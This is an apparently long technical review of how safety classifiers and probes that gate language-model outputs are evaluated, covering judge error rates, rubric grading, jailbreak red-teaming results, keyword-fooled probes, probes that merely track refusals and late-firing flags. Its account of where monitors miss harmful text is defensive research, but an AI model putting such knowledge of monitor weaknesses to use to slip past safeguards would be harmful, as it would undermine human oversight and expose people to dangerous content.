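Wrong labels also limit how small an error rate a test can confirm. If 0.74% of the texts labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect classifier appears to have a false positive rate of 0.74%. Anthropic's researchers compared their 2026 classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1% on ordinary conversations. They could not use a test set with that many wrong labels to distinguish such a classifier from one with several times as many false positives.

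Sharma and colleagues used a language model to invent new attacks and other models to judge whether each attack had produced harmful text. Many of the attacks that passed had not obtained an answer to the original question, and training on these mislabeled attacks made the classifiers do worse on the automated tests. The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each output with a reference answer and kept only the attacks whose outputs overlapped enough with that answer. They use much the same comparison to grade outputs when they test a gate.

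### Grading outputs against a rubric

Testing a gate can involve thousands of outputs, and a language model usually decides which of them are harmful. Asking the model only whether an output is harmful works poorly, because a response can sound alarming but contain nothing useful. Sharma and colleagues instead measure how much of a full answer the output contains.

1. A helpful-only model answers the test question several times with no gate in place.
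2. A language model lists the key phrases in five of these answers, grouped by topic, and then combines the lists into one rubric. A typical answer contains between 8 and 18 topics.
3. To grade an output, a language model first works out whether it might be encoded or in another language, and if so rewrites it in plain English.
4. A grader model counts the topics that the output covers. One matching phrase is enough for a topic.
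5. In the automated tests, a final model reads the question, the output and the count, and decides whether the output really answers the question. The public bug-bounty programme, which paid people for finding jailbreaks, did without this step.

A separate filter removes refusals. The pass mark depends on α, the average number of rubric topics that the helpful-only answers cover. An output had to cover at least max(2, ⌈α/4⌉) topics in the automated tests and at least ⌈α/2⌉ in the bounty programme, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

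Suppose the question were how to bake sourdough bread, and the rubric had 12 topics, including the ratio of water to flour, the rising time and the oven temperature. If a typical full answer covers eight of them, an output needs to cover two topics to pass the automated test and four to pass the bounty test. Both thresholds are low, so the grader will tend to count a partial answer as a success for the attacker, which is the safer error for a developer testing its own defence.

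The weakness of this method is that it counts phrases. A general essay on fermentation might mention rising times and oven temperatures without enabling anyone to bake a loaf. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading had difficulty separating harmless knowledge from information someone could act on, and that this may have caused errors in both directions. In the bounty programme, some of the highest-scoring outputs scored well because they were long. The researchers believe that many of these were much less helpful than their scores suggested.

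Scores that are too low are harder to notice than scores that are too high. An output that reaches the same goal as the reference answers by a method they don't mention contains few of the expected phrases, so it scores low. The rubric's only source of truth is also the helpful-only model, so if that model gets a temperature wrong every time, outputs earn a point for the wrong temperature.

Sharma and colleagues read outputs themselves and found that the judge marked fewer harmless ones as harmful when the counting and the final decision were separate steps. Measuring how many harmful outputs a judge misses takes more work, because people have to read the outputs it marked as harmless.

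### How often a judge is wrong

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did that reading for the judge they use to compare companies' safeguards. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gives each response three scores from 0 to 1: how fully it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of the harmful content listed in a rubric it contains. An attack counts as successful only if the first two scores each reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5. Because all three conditions must hold, the judge seldom counts a harmless response as a success, but it misses many attacks that did succeed.

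Five members of the FAR.AI red team labelled 600 responses by hand. A second person independently labelled a fifth of these, and agreement between the two labels was 0.80 by Cohen's kappa. The judge disagreed with the first human labels on 84 responses, which reviewers relabelled without seeing the judge's verdict, the first label or the kind of disagreement.

| | First human labels | After the review |
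|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks according to people | 260 | 246 |
| Of these, overlooked by the judge | 74 (28.5%) | 58 (23.6%) |
| Unsuccessful attacks according to people | 340 | 354 |
| Of these, wrongly counted as successes by the judge | 10 (2.9%) | 8 (2.3%) |

The reviewers sided with the judge in 18 of the 84 cases. When harm is rare, a few human labelling errors can account for all the harm recorded, as they did for GPT-5.5. The first labels had marked five of its 100 responses as successful attacks, none of which the judge had flagged. The review rejected all five, reversing the finding that the judge had missed them.

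The review also tends to overstate the judge's accuracy. It covered only the responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so relabelling could only raise the judge's score or leave it unchanged. The other 516 responses, on which they agreed, must include some that both got wrong. Correcting those labels would lower the judge's score.

With a kappa of 0.80 and about 43% of responses labelled as successes, two people would disagree on roughly 10% of responses, or about 60 out of 600. The review reversed 18 labels among the 84 disputed responses. That leaves about 40 among the other 516 that a second reader might have labelled differently. Not all of those first labels would be wrong, but if 18 were, the judge's agreement would be 86%, the same as before the review, instead of the 89% that Timm and colleagues report. Relabelling a random sample of the undisputed responses as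 well would remove the bias that comes from reviewing only the disputed ones.

The figure of 23.6% also depends on how the researchers chose the responses. All of the confirmed successes came from two models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the judge had counted about half of the sampled responses from these models as successes. Of the 206 it had not counted, 58 (28%) were real successes. If the judge's verdicts were equally reliable in a test of 1,000 attacks, and it counted only 200 as successful, about 194 of those 200 would be real successes, but so would about 225 of the other 800. The judge would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

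A judge's errors can also distort comparisons. This judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, so a model's safeguards could appear stronger in biology only because the judge misses more attacks there. Timm and colleagues found that the judge's miss rates for the two susceptible models (23.0% for Grok and 24.7% for Gemini) were close enough that its errors would not change how the models compare.

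### Correcting a measured rate of harm

When harm is rare, a judge with low error rates can still give a badly wrong total. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 harmful ones and wrongly flags 995 harmless ones. The total of 1,445, or about 1.4% of outputs, is nearly three times the true number, and more than two-thirds of the flagged outputs are harmless.

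Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful (0.90 in the example), and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless (0.99). The corrected rate is (0.01445 − 0.01) / 0.89, which recovers the original 0.5%.

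The correction needs accurate values for both sensitivity and specificity, and when harm is rare, a small error in specificity changes the result greatly. If a researcher observes the same 1.445% and assumes that the judge wrongly counts 0.5% of harmless outputs as harmful, the corrected rate is about 1.1%. Assuming 1.4% instead gives a corrected rate of about 0.05%, and assuming 1.5% gives a negative one. Based on the 354 unsuccessful attacks in the leaderboard's sample, that judge's false-positive rate could be anywhere between 1.1% and 4.4%, which is far too wide a range for this correction. Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 outputs that people had confirmed to be harmless.

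Comparing outputs with the gate off and on raises the same issue. If the true rate of harm falls from 10% to 0.5%, a reduction of 95%, the judge in the example would report a fall from 9.9% to 1.4%, a reduction of about 85%. The gate appears weaker than it is because it can't lower the number of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. The harmful outputs that the judge misses do not distort this comparison much, provided it misses the same share with the gate off and on.

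### When the writer, the labeller and the judge share a blind spot

That proviso can fail when related models carry out every step. In the system Sharma and colleagues describe, the classifiers are Claude models, and language models write the training examples, reference answers and rubric, and also grade the outputs. The prompt for writing the rubric includes the constitution's lists of harmful and harmless topics, so a gap in the constitution can affect both the training data and the grading.

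Suppose these models all fail to recognise some dangerous procedure, perhaps because people usually describe it in the vocabulary of an old trade. The training data contains no harmful examples of it, so the classifier gives it low scores. The rubric lacks the relevant phrases, so an output that explains the procedure earns no points. The choice of test prompts can also hide the problem, because the researchers dropped prompts that failed to produce a harmful response from an unprotected model, and they used language models to classify responses as harmful. The results from each stage would then seem consistent, even though every stage had missed the procedure.

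The Rogan–Gladen correction does not help here. If 100 of 1,000 ungated outputs are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. A gate that has learned to detect exactly the same harm blocks those 90, leaving ten harmful outputs among the 1,000. The judge flags none of these ten but wrongly flags about ten of the 990 harmless outputs, so the measured rate is 1%. The correction lowers this to zero, although the true rate is 1%. It fails because it assumes the judge's sensitivity is still 90%, when its sensitivity to the harm that gets past the gate is 0%.

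This argument shows that a blind spot could stay hidden, but not how large it might be. The relabelled WildGuardMix prompts offer a hint. The students changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, from safe to harmful, against 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that such disguises fool automated labellers more than people. These prompts may also simply be harder to label, in which case people would disagree about them more often too.

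Having people check part of the data can catch harm that all the models miss only if they read some of the outputs that all the models consider harmless. The red-teamers at FAR.AI did, because they labelled a sample before anyone looked for disagreements. The experts who labelled training data for Xiang and colleagues did not, since they saw only items on which the models' votes split three ways. Three experts did audit every item in that study's test set, but the models' votes served as provisional labels, and people may be inclined to accept a suggested answer.

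If people read 300 outputs that the models labelled harmless and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of such outputs could still be harmful. Lowering that limit to 0.1% means reading about 3,000 and finding no harm. The readers also need to know the subject. The FAR.AI labellers were experienced at attacking models but were not experts in chemistry or biology, so they judged whether a technical answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. They could not rule out that a detailed answer was wrong, or that a vague-looking one would have given a chemist exact instructions.

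Another reply is to use judges from different developers. Timm and colleagues built their rubrics with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded with GPT-5.4-mini and labelled responses from Grok, Gemini, Claude and GPT models. Hollinsworth and colleagues used three judges on one group of examples, about false reports of what a software tool had returned: a Qwen model that was shown the intended label, and a Gemma model and a tiebreaker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that were not. Mixing developers guards against mistakes specific to one company's models. It does less to prevent mistakes that come from shared training data, and it does not make a weak judge accurate. The leaderboard's judge still missed nearly a quarter of the successful attacks in the sample.

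An outside judge's agreement with people is a fair test only when compared with how often people agree with one another. Ferrao and colleagues used a Gemma model to judge whether a machine's description of a user's intent matched a human's. On whether to reject a description, the model agreed with an expert in 74% of 100 cases (a kappa of 0.48), and a second person agreed with the expert modestly more often, in 80% (0.60). But when the choice was between a good, a decent and a bad match, the model agreed with the second person in only 51% of cases, so how good it looked depended on which person it was compared with.

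An overall agreement figure also doesn't show whether the judge and the gate miss the same harmful outputs, which matters most for the shared-error argument. To test this, researchers could collect outputs that people have confirmed to be harmful and sort them by whether the gate stopped them. If the judge misses 10% of the outputs that the gate stopped and 10% of those it let through, their errors are unrelated and the Rogan–Gladen correction is safe to use. If the judge instead misses 60% of those the gate let through, the measured rate of harm with the gate running is far too low. Harmful outputs that the gate let through would take the most work to collect, because people would have to search for them among outputs that neither the gate nor the judge had flagged.

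## Tests of whether the token score follows the harmful content

Even with correct labels and a reliable judge, a guard can classify most whole responses correctly using only the prompts. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless prompts with harmless answers, and 100 harmful prompts, of which the model answered 90 and refused 10. A guard that ignores the responses and flags every harmful prompt is right about 190 of the 200 responses, or 95%. But its scores on harmful prompts would be high from the first token, so they couldn't help decide when to stop a response.

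The token score can also follow dangerous-sounding words, or signs that the model is about to refuse, instead of the harmful content. To tell whether it follows such a cue or the content, researchers need test cases that contain one without the other.

### One prompt, two answers

Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs. Each pair is one prompt with two answers, a safe one and one that turns harmful partway through. A guard handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful answer and not the safe one. A guard that uses only the prompt gives both answers the same result, so it gets every pair wrong.

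The guard from Lenin and colleagues' first training phase correctly flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe answer. Because it gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, its verdicts seem to have depended little on the answers. In the other 46 or so pairs, it always picked the harmful answer, so it must have made some use of the text. Lenin and colleagues base their case on the absence of reversed verdicts, since a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. This is weaker evidence, because a perfect guard would also produce no reversed verdicts.

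It also flagged harmful answers too early, with the median first flag coming 40 tokens before the harmful content began. The pair test ignores timing, so a flag on harmless opening text still counts as correct. A later, intermediate model had a similar problem, with 37.4% of its false positives occurring within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, when the model had processed the whole prompt but only one token of the answer, its score was 0.59 on the safe responses it went on to flag and 0.24 on those it did not.

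The second phase of training, which used paired answers, was meant to fix this. Across six public test sets, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912, and the guard missed 19.5% of harmful responses, down from 30.2%. The largest improvement was on XSTest-Response, where most responses are safe answers to prompts that only sound risky. On WildGuardTest, the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the miss rate rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. On Aegis 2.0, the guard still flagged 27% of safe responses, almost as many as before.

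The released guard is the average of the old and new models, and averaging undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the new model alone caught 72.6% of the harmful answers in the paired set, while the equal average caught 47.6%. On the public test sets, the average had the higher F1, at 81.0 against 76.3. Selecting by F1 would therefore have favoured the average, even though it was worse at detecting harm that starts partway through an answer.

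A guard can also pass the pair test by learning cues unrelated to harm. In an early version of the new training data, different language models wrote the safe and the harmful answers. Training on it raised the pair score from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to tell the two writers apart, and they later had the same model write both answers. But the 332 test pairs come from the same process as the new training data, which favours guards trained on it, so pairs written by someone else would be a fairer test.

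### Onsets marked by people

In those pairs, the researchers knew the onset because they built each harmful answer from two pieces. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had annotators mark every token that carried explicit risk, using 300 responses from public test sets. They counted the first marked token as the onset, then recorded where three streaming guards first fired, as a fraction of the response's length.

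Two of the guards, the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard and the largest Streaming Content Monitor, were trained on token labels. Both flagged harm near the beginning of responses much more often than the human marks justified. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the guards reacting to single words before any harmful content has appeared.

The third guard was their own, and its first flags followed the human marks closely. It needs no token labels. It takes the activations of a guard that judges finished texts and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. For each feature j, the researchers compare its peak activation in safe and unsafe texts:

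s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

Here μ is the mean of the peaks and σ is their standard deviation. The score at each token uses only the features with the highest s_j, typically 32. It is the sum of those features' activations at that token, each multiplied by its s_j.

This result warrants caution because Fang and colleagues were testing their own guard against its rivals, and they chose responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate. That choice excludes answers that drift gradually into harm, where timing is hardest. It may also favour their method, which uses peak activations on the assumption that particular keywords or short phrases often trigger the risk. If the annotators mark explicit tokens in these responses, a good keyword detector will fire in the right place.

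They also compared the overall distributions of onset and first-flag positions, rather than comparing the two positions within each response. Suppose one response turns harmful 20% of the way through and another at 80%. A guard that first flags the first response at 80% and the second at 20% would match the onset distribution exactly, even though it flagged one response far too late and the other well before it turned harmful. Subtracting the onset position from the first-flag position in each response would reveal both errors.

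Stopping a harmful response too early does little damage in itself, but a guard that stops one during a harmless opening would probably also stop harmless responses that open the same way. This test could not show how often that happens because all 300 responses contained harm.

### Words that sound dangerous

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested directly for keyword dependence. They paired about 64 terms from a biological-weapons constitution, such as the names of dangerous agents and toxins, with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about a word's origin. A language model wrote a prompt for every pair. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and the researchers kept the 448 it rated clearly innocent.

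Every probe tested was worse at separating harmful exchanges from these prompts than from ordinary harmless text. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier had the same weakness, so the problem is not limited to linear probes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

One of the probes used the loss from Anthropic's 2026 system, which two of the same researchers had helped to develop. He and colleagues argue that, because that loss depends mostly on the highest-scoring tokens, it lets a few alarming words decide the verdict. Their alternative keeps the running averages over 16 tokens but bases the verdict on the mean of the eight highest averages:

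z_seq = (1/8) · Σ z̄_t, summed over the eight highest z̄_t

They also add a penalty when the scores within a harmless exchange vary a lot. On the keyword prompts, this raised AUROC by 1.5 points for a probe on a Llama model and by 2.7 points for one on a Qwen model.

On other biology tests, AUROC rose by less than one point. The improvement was much clearer on a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which rose from 65.4 to 82.2 out of 100 with the Llama model. The researchers' explanation, that the method requires several parts of the text to support a verdict, may be wrong. Neighbouring averages share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one very high-scoring token raises 16 averages, enough to fill all eight places. The penalty for uneven scores may discourage this, but the eight-average rule improved results even without the penalty.

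Vocabulary is only part of the problem. He et al. compared one set of harmful chemistry exchanges with several kinds of harmless text, using the same restricted version of AUROC. With the Llama model, their probe scored 87.6 against random WildChat conversations but only 68.0 against WildChat conversations about chemistry. It scored 99.9 against exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics. Those questions are also full of technical terms, so something else about real chemistry conversations must make them hard for the probe to distinguish from harmful exchanges. The researchers report that long professional discussions remain difficult.

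A token-level miss measure can show which words in a text make it hard to let that text through without missing harmful exchanges. It treats the score at each token as the gate's threshold and gives the share of harmful exchanges whose highest score falls below it. In one example, a novelist wants a name for a fictional disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola". If the score at that word were higher than the peak scores of 30% of harmful exchanges, a gate that let the novelist through would have to miss those 30%.

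This measure makes probes with different scoring scales comparable, and it identifies the word responsible. If the score of an exchange is its highest token score, then averaging the measure at the highest-scoring token of each harmless text gives exactly 1 − AUROC. He and colleagues show the measure only on individual examples, including two failures where someone asks for help with a video game about spreading a plague. Those examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

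### The model's own refusal

The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system reads the activations of the model it guards, which may also reveal whether the model is about to refuse. Because models mostly refuse harmful requests, a probe that had learned to detect a coming refusal would look accurate in most tests. It would fail when a jailbreak caused the model to answer, which is when the probe is needed.

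*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested for this in 15 open models. It used 1,712 harmful requests reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappings, and 536 harmless requests that had similar wrappings or contained an alarming word, such as "assassinate" in a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

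They then tried readers, classifiers that score a request from the model's activations. Any reader can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so they set each reader's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. The table gives medians across the 15 models.

| What scores the request | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 24.1% |
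| A classifier that sees only the words of the request | 23.9% |
| A linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| A small neural network, at the end of the request | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model from Meta | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

Latent Guard is a published method that checks whether the activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. In the last row it learned from the 200 examples of its original recipe, whereas the other trained readers in the table learned from 4,000.

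Latent Guard did best just before the reply, but by then the model has largely settled whether to refuse. To find out whether the reader was picking up that decision, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that exactly one of them had refused. They calculated

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

where π_AB is the probability that A's reader gives a higher score to a request that A refused than to one that A answered, and π_BA is the same for B. If both readers respond to the request alone, and in the same way, then whatever raises π_AB lowers π_BA by the same amount, and Π is 0. At the end of the request, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04. Just before the reply it was 0.23, about half the value for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal (0.45). The more successful version was reading the model's decision to a considerable extent.

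The totals in the table do not show how much a reader would add to a gate, because the gate works alongside the model's refusals. If the model refuses a share r of harmful requests, a reader catches

r · h_ref + (1 − r) · h_ans

where h_ref and h_ans are the shares it flags among refused and answered requests. Only the second term adds protection. Latent Guard's 24.1% could consist entirely of requests that the model refused anyway, which would add nothing. If it flagged refused and answered requests equally often, it would add about 16 points to the model's 32.1%, at the price of more false alarms.

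Just before the reply, the reader flagged 94% of refused requests and 18% of answered ones, so it added about 12 points. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An audit of 135 harmful requests that the models had supposedly answered found harmful help in only 13 of the replies.

The comparison also depends on which harmless requests are used to set the threshold. When all 536 were used, the linear probe performed about as well as the model's refusals. When only the requests with alarming words were used, the probe beat the refusals by 47 percentage points, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappings. When only the requests in jailbreak wrappings were used, it fell eight points behind. The probe had learned not to flag requests just for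 containing violent words, but it had become more likely to flag requests in jailbreak wrappings.

All these readers score a request before the model has written anything. A probe that runs during the response also uses activations from the harmful text, so it may depend less on the decision to refuse. To test this, researchers could feed the same finished answers to several models and calculate Π for their probes at each token. If a probe gave lower scores to harmful text that its own model would have written, the gate would be weakest against successful jailbreaks.

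### Text that appears before the flag

A token score can follow the harmful content accurately and still rise too late. Researchers can measure this by cutting each response at the flag and judging the text before it, or by counting the tokens between the start of the harmful content and the flag.

Sharma and colleagues used the first method and found harmful text before the flag in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. The denominator includes attempts in which the output classifier never fired. If the classifier had blocked 2,000 of the 10,000 responses, the 117 late catches would be about 6% of its blocks, and if it had blocked 500, they would be 23%. The share of all attempts indicates how much harmful text attackers got this way, but the share of blocks is the figure to use for comparing two classifiers because it indicates how often each one fires too late.

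Cunningham and colleagues counted a flag anywhere in an exchange as a successful defence. Cutting their stored exchanges at the first flag and grading the text before it for harm would give a second success rate. The difference between the two rates would be the share of exchanges flagged only after harmful text had appeared.

The second method needs responses in which the start of the harm is marked, but many studies report only how far into a response the first flag came. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their detector of the same name with an earlier one, Kelp, on responses from three open models. On one set, TRACE caught 87.0% of harmful responses with a false positive rate of 8.1%, and its median first flag came 17.0% of the way through. Kelp caught 82.4% with a false positive rate of 6.7%, at a median of 10.8%. Kelp may have detected the harm sooner or flagged responses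 before they became harmful. Garg and colleagues note that the point where their detector's score crosses the threshold does not show where the harm begins, since they trained it only on labels for whole responses.

In TRACE, the way the score accumulates also affects the timing. The detector estimates a small risk q at each token and combines the estimates into a total that can never fall:

R_t = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

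If q stayed at 0.002 for every token of a harmless response, the total would still pass the threshold of 0.5 after 347 tokens. On one of the two datasets, most of the false positives from both detectors came from the longest fifth of the responses.

Where onsets are available, early and late flags need separate totals. If half of a guard's flags come 40 tokens too early and half come 40 tokens too late, the average delay is zero even though every flag is mistimed. An operator can also use the spread of the late flags to decide how much text to hold back. If 95% of late flags come within 40 tokens of the onset, a 40-token buffer would keep the harmful text from the user in those cases.

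### Calibration by position

A gate normally applies the same threshold at token 5 and at token 500, which makes sense only if a score means the same thing at both. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event occurs. For a classifier that forecasts whether the whole response will be harmful, such as Sharma and colleagues', about 30% of responses scoring about 0.3 at a given token should turn out to be harmful. For one that describes the text so far, such as HaloGuard 2.0, about 30% of those responses should already have passed the onset of harmful content. A calibration test has to cover early, middle and late tokens separately and use data with a realistic share of harmful responses.

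Checking each position separately is still not enough, because a gate acts the first time any token crosses the threshold. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful. At each token, independently of the others, a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 8.1% of harmful responses and 0.1% of harmless ones, and a low score to the rest. At any one token, 90% of the responses scoring 0.9 are harmful, so the score is calibrated. But over 500 tokens, nearly all harmful responses and 39% of harmless ones reach 0.9 at least once. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would stop all of these responses, and only 22% of them would be harmful.

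If the token score is a forecast that makes full use of the text so far, at least 90% of the responses that ever cross 0.9 will be harmful, however long they are. Researchers can check this by letting responses run to the end, as in a shadow deployment, and having people judge a sample of those that crossed 0.9.

The table sets out the tests that a token score should pass.

| Test | If the score follows the content | If it follows something else |
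|---|---|---|
| Safe and harmful answers to the same prompt | It crosses the threshold only in the harmful answer, after the onset | Both answers get the same verdict, often within a few tokens |
| Onsets marked by people who have not seen the scores | The first flag is close to the onset in each response | Flags come well before or after the onset, even if the average position is right |
| Harmless text with dangerous words, and harmful text without them | It is low for the first and high for the second | It rises and falls with the words |
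| The same text read by probes on several models | It does not depend on which models would refuse | It is higher for the models that would refuse |
| Responses cut at the first flag | The remaining text is harmless | The remaining text is already harmful |
| Calibration at each position and at the first crossing | It matches the observed share of harm in short and long responses | False alarms pile up at certain positions or in long responses |

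The first, third and fifth tests should use the threshold the gate will use in deployment. Almost any guard can pass the test on cut responses if its threshold is low enough, because it stops everything early. It can also pass the test on harmless text with dangerous words if its threshold is high enough, because it rarely fires.

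## Experiments that compare outputs with the gate on and off

Researchers compare what users would get with the gate on and off, because a gate can act at the right moment and still reduce harm only slightly. What the user sees instead may be nearly as harmful as what the gate removed, or the gate may miss most of the harm.

### How much harm a gate removes

Let H_off be the harm in an exchange's output with the gate off, and H_on the harm with the gate on. In the simplest case, each is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The average reduction has a flagged part and an unflagged part:

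E[H_off − H_on] = P(flag) · E[H_off − H_on | flag] + P(no flag) · E[H_off − H_on | no flag]

E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "among". If the gate leaves unflagged outputs untouched, H_off and H_on are equal for those outputs, and the second part is zero:

reduction = P(flag) · (E[H_off | flag] − E[H_on | flag])

Residual harm also includes the harm among unflagged exchanges:

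residual = P(flag) · E[H_on | flag] + P(no flag) · E[H_off | no flag]

Suppose a gate flags 500 of a million exchanges, the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues recorded in their shadow deployment. The other numbers here are invented. Of those 500 exchanges, 400 would have been harmful without the gate and 20 still are, perhaps because the gate fired late. The reduction is 0.0005 × (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.00038, or 380 harmful outputs per million exchanges. The share of all harm this prevents depends on the total number of harmful exchanges.

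| | 410 harmful exchanges in total | 1,000 harmful exchanges in total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful and unflagged | 10 | 600 |
| Harmful outputs removed | 380 | 380 |
| Residual harm | 30 | 620 |
| Share of harm removed | 93% | 38% |

The operator's records of flagged exchanges would be the same in both cases. A test on a fixed set of attacks avoids this problem because researchers can judge every output, flagged or not.

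If a gate stops responses, researchers can let the model finish out of the user's sight and compare the full text with the part the user would have seen. If a gate steers or resamples, they have to generate and judge two responses, one with the gate on and one with it off, and these may differ partly by chance.

The formula also assumes that the gate does not change what people ask. If the 380 removed outputs were for 380 different people, and 95 of them reworded their request and got a harmful answer that was not flagged, the true reduction would be 285. Those 95 exchanges would not have happened with the gate off. Repeated attempts can also make a low success rate misleading. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

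The comparison can also underestimate how much harm the gate prevents. Some people stop sending harmful requests after a flag, and others disguise their requests in ways that make the model's answers less useful. Randomly assigning people to have the gate on or off, and measuring how much harmful content each person obtains, would capture all these effects. But for weapons information, this would mean deliberately leaving some people without the safeguard.

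### The Constitutional Classifiers comparisons

Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the prompts from their bug-bounty programme through several versions of their system. They counted an attack as successful if the output had at least half the detail of an average helpful-only answer.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
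| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The safety-trained model is the right baseline because a company would normally release that model with or without a gate. The two classifiers reduced successful attacks by about 96% compared with this baseline.

The input classifier, which reads only the prompt, accounts for 12 of the 13.5 percentage points of that reduction. The output classifier, which scores each token of the response, stopped three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded, or 1.5 points. It might have stopped many of the attacks the input classifier caught, but the comparison has no version with only the output classifier, so the separate effect of the token scores is unknown.

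The 16% for a model with no safety training looks surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so even an unrestricted model did not answer the original question. With no gate to get past, the same people would probably have asked more directly and got more, so the 14% likely understates what attackers could get from the model with the gate off.

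The second comparison used automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreak techniques and kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. On held-out attacks, the success rate fell from 86% for the safety-trained model to less than 5% with both classifiers.

The two baselines, 14% and 86%, differ largely because of how the researchers chose the prompts. The first set contained many failed experiments, while the second contained only attacks that worked on an unrestricted model. The relative reductions are similar, at about 96% and at least 94%, but the absolute reductions are 13.5 and more than 81 percentage points. An absolute reduction on a set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how many harmful outputs the gate would prevent in live use.

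Part of the residual harm came from exchanges that the gate flagged. In the check of 10,000 outputs that found 117 late catches, the system blocked 96.7% of them all. Even if the 330 outputs it didn't block were all harmful, the late catches would make up about a quarter of the residual harm.

### Settings chosen on the test data

If researchers choose a setting because it does best on a set of attacks, its score on those attacks will tend to overstate how well it does on new ones, because some of its advantage was luck.

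Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by how many attacks the classifiers caught in their "jailbreaking dataset", and they do not describe setting aside separate attacks for this choice. They call some attacks held-out because the techniques did not appear in the classifiers' training augmentations, but the researchers could still have used those attacks to set the thresholds.

Choosing thresholds this way probably had a small effect on the measured success rate. With 5,681 held-out attacks and a true success rate of 5%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Among 100 unrelated settings that all had a true rate of 5%, the lowest measured rate would be about 4.3%. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same results, so the bias from choosing among them should be smaller. But the attacks share ten questions, so they contain less independent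 information than 5,681 separate attacks would.

Repeated development on the same tests could matter more. Sharma and colleagues recommend an evaluation set for "hill climbing", meaning a long series of small improvements, and suggest updating the constitution when evaluations reveal weaknesses. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but each round of improvement makes the score on that set a poorer guide to how the classifier will handle attacks that nobody has tried yet.

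The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Although the prompts used unfamiliar techniques, the resulting answers may still have resembled those in the training data. These attacks also tended to impair the model, and its odd text may have been easier to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers would recognise a new kind of harmful answer.

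The evidence on refusals in ordinary traffic is more reliable because the researchers measured them on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations that they had not used to set the thresholds. To limit false alarms, they had set the thresholds using WildChat and OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues set most thresholds for their human red-teaming experiments by the refusal rate on WildChat, so those thresholds were not fitted to particular attacks. For one two-stage system, however, they set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of earlier internal attacks. Paid red-teamers then wrote new attacks on the finished systems.

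The researchers' comparisons of loss functions and averaging windows are more exposed to this problem, because the winning combination's score on the stored exchanges is probably a little too good. The 2026 ensemble of probe and larger classifier would have the same problem if the researchers chose its weights on the exchanges they used to report its performance. The bias would probably be small, because combining two scores means tuning only one proportion. Testing the fixed weights on attacks collected later would remove this bias.

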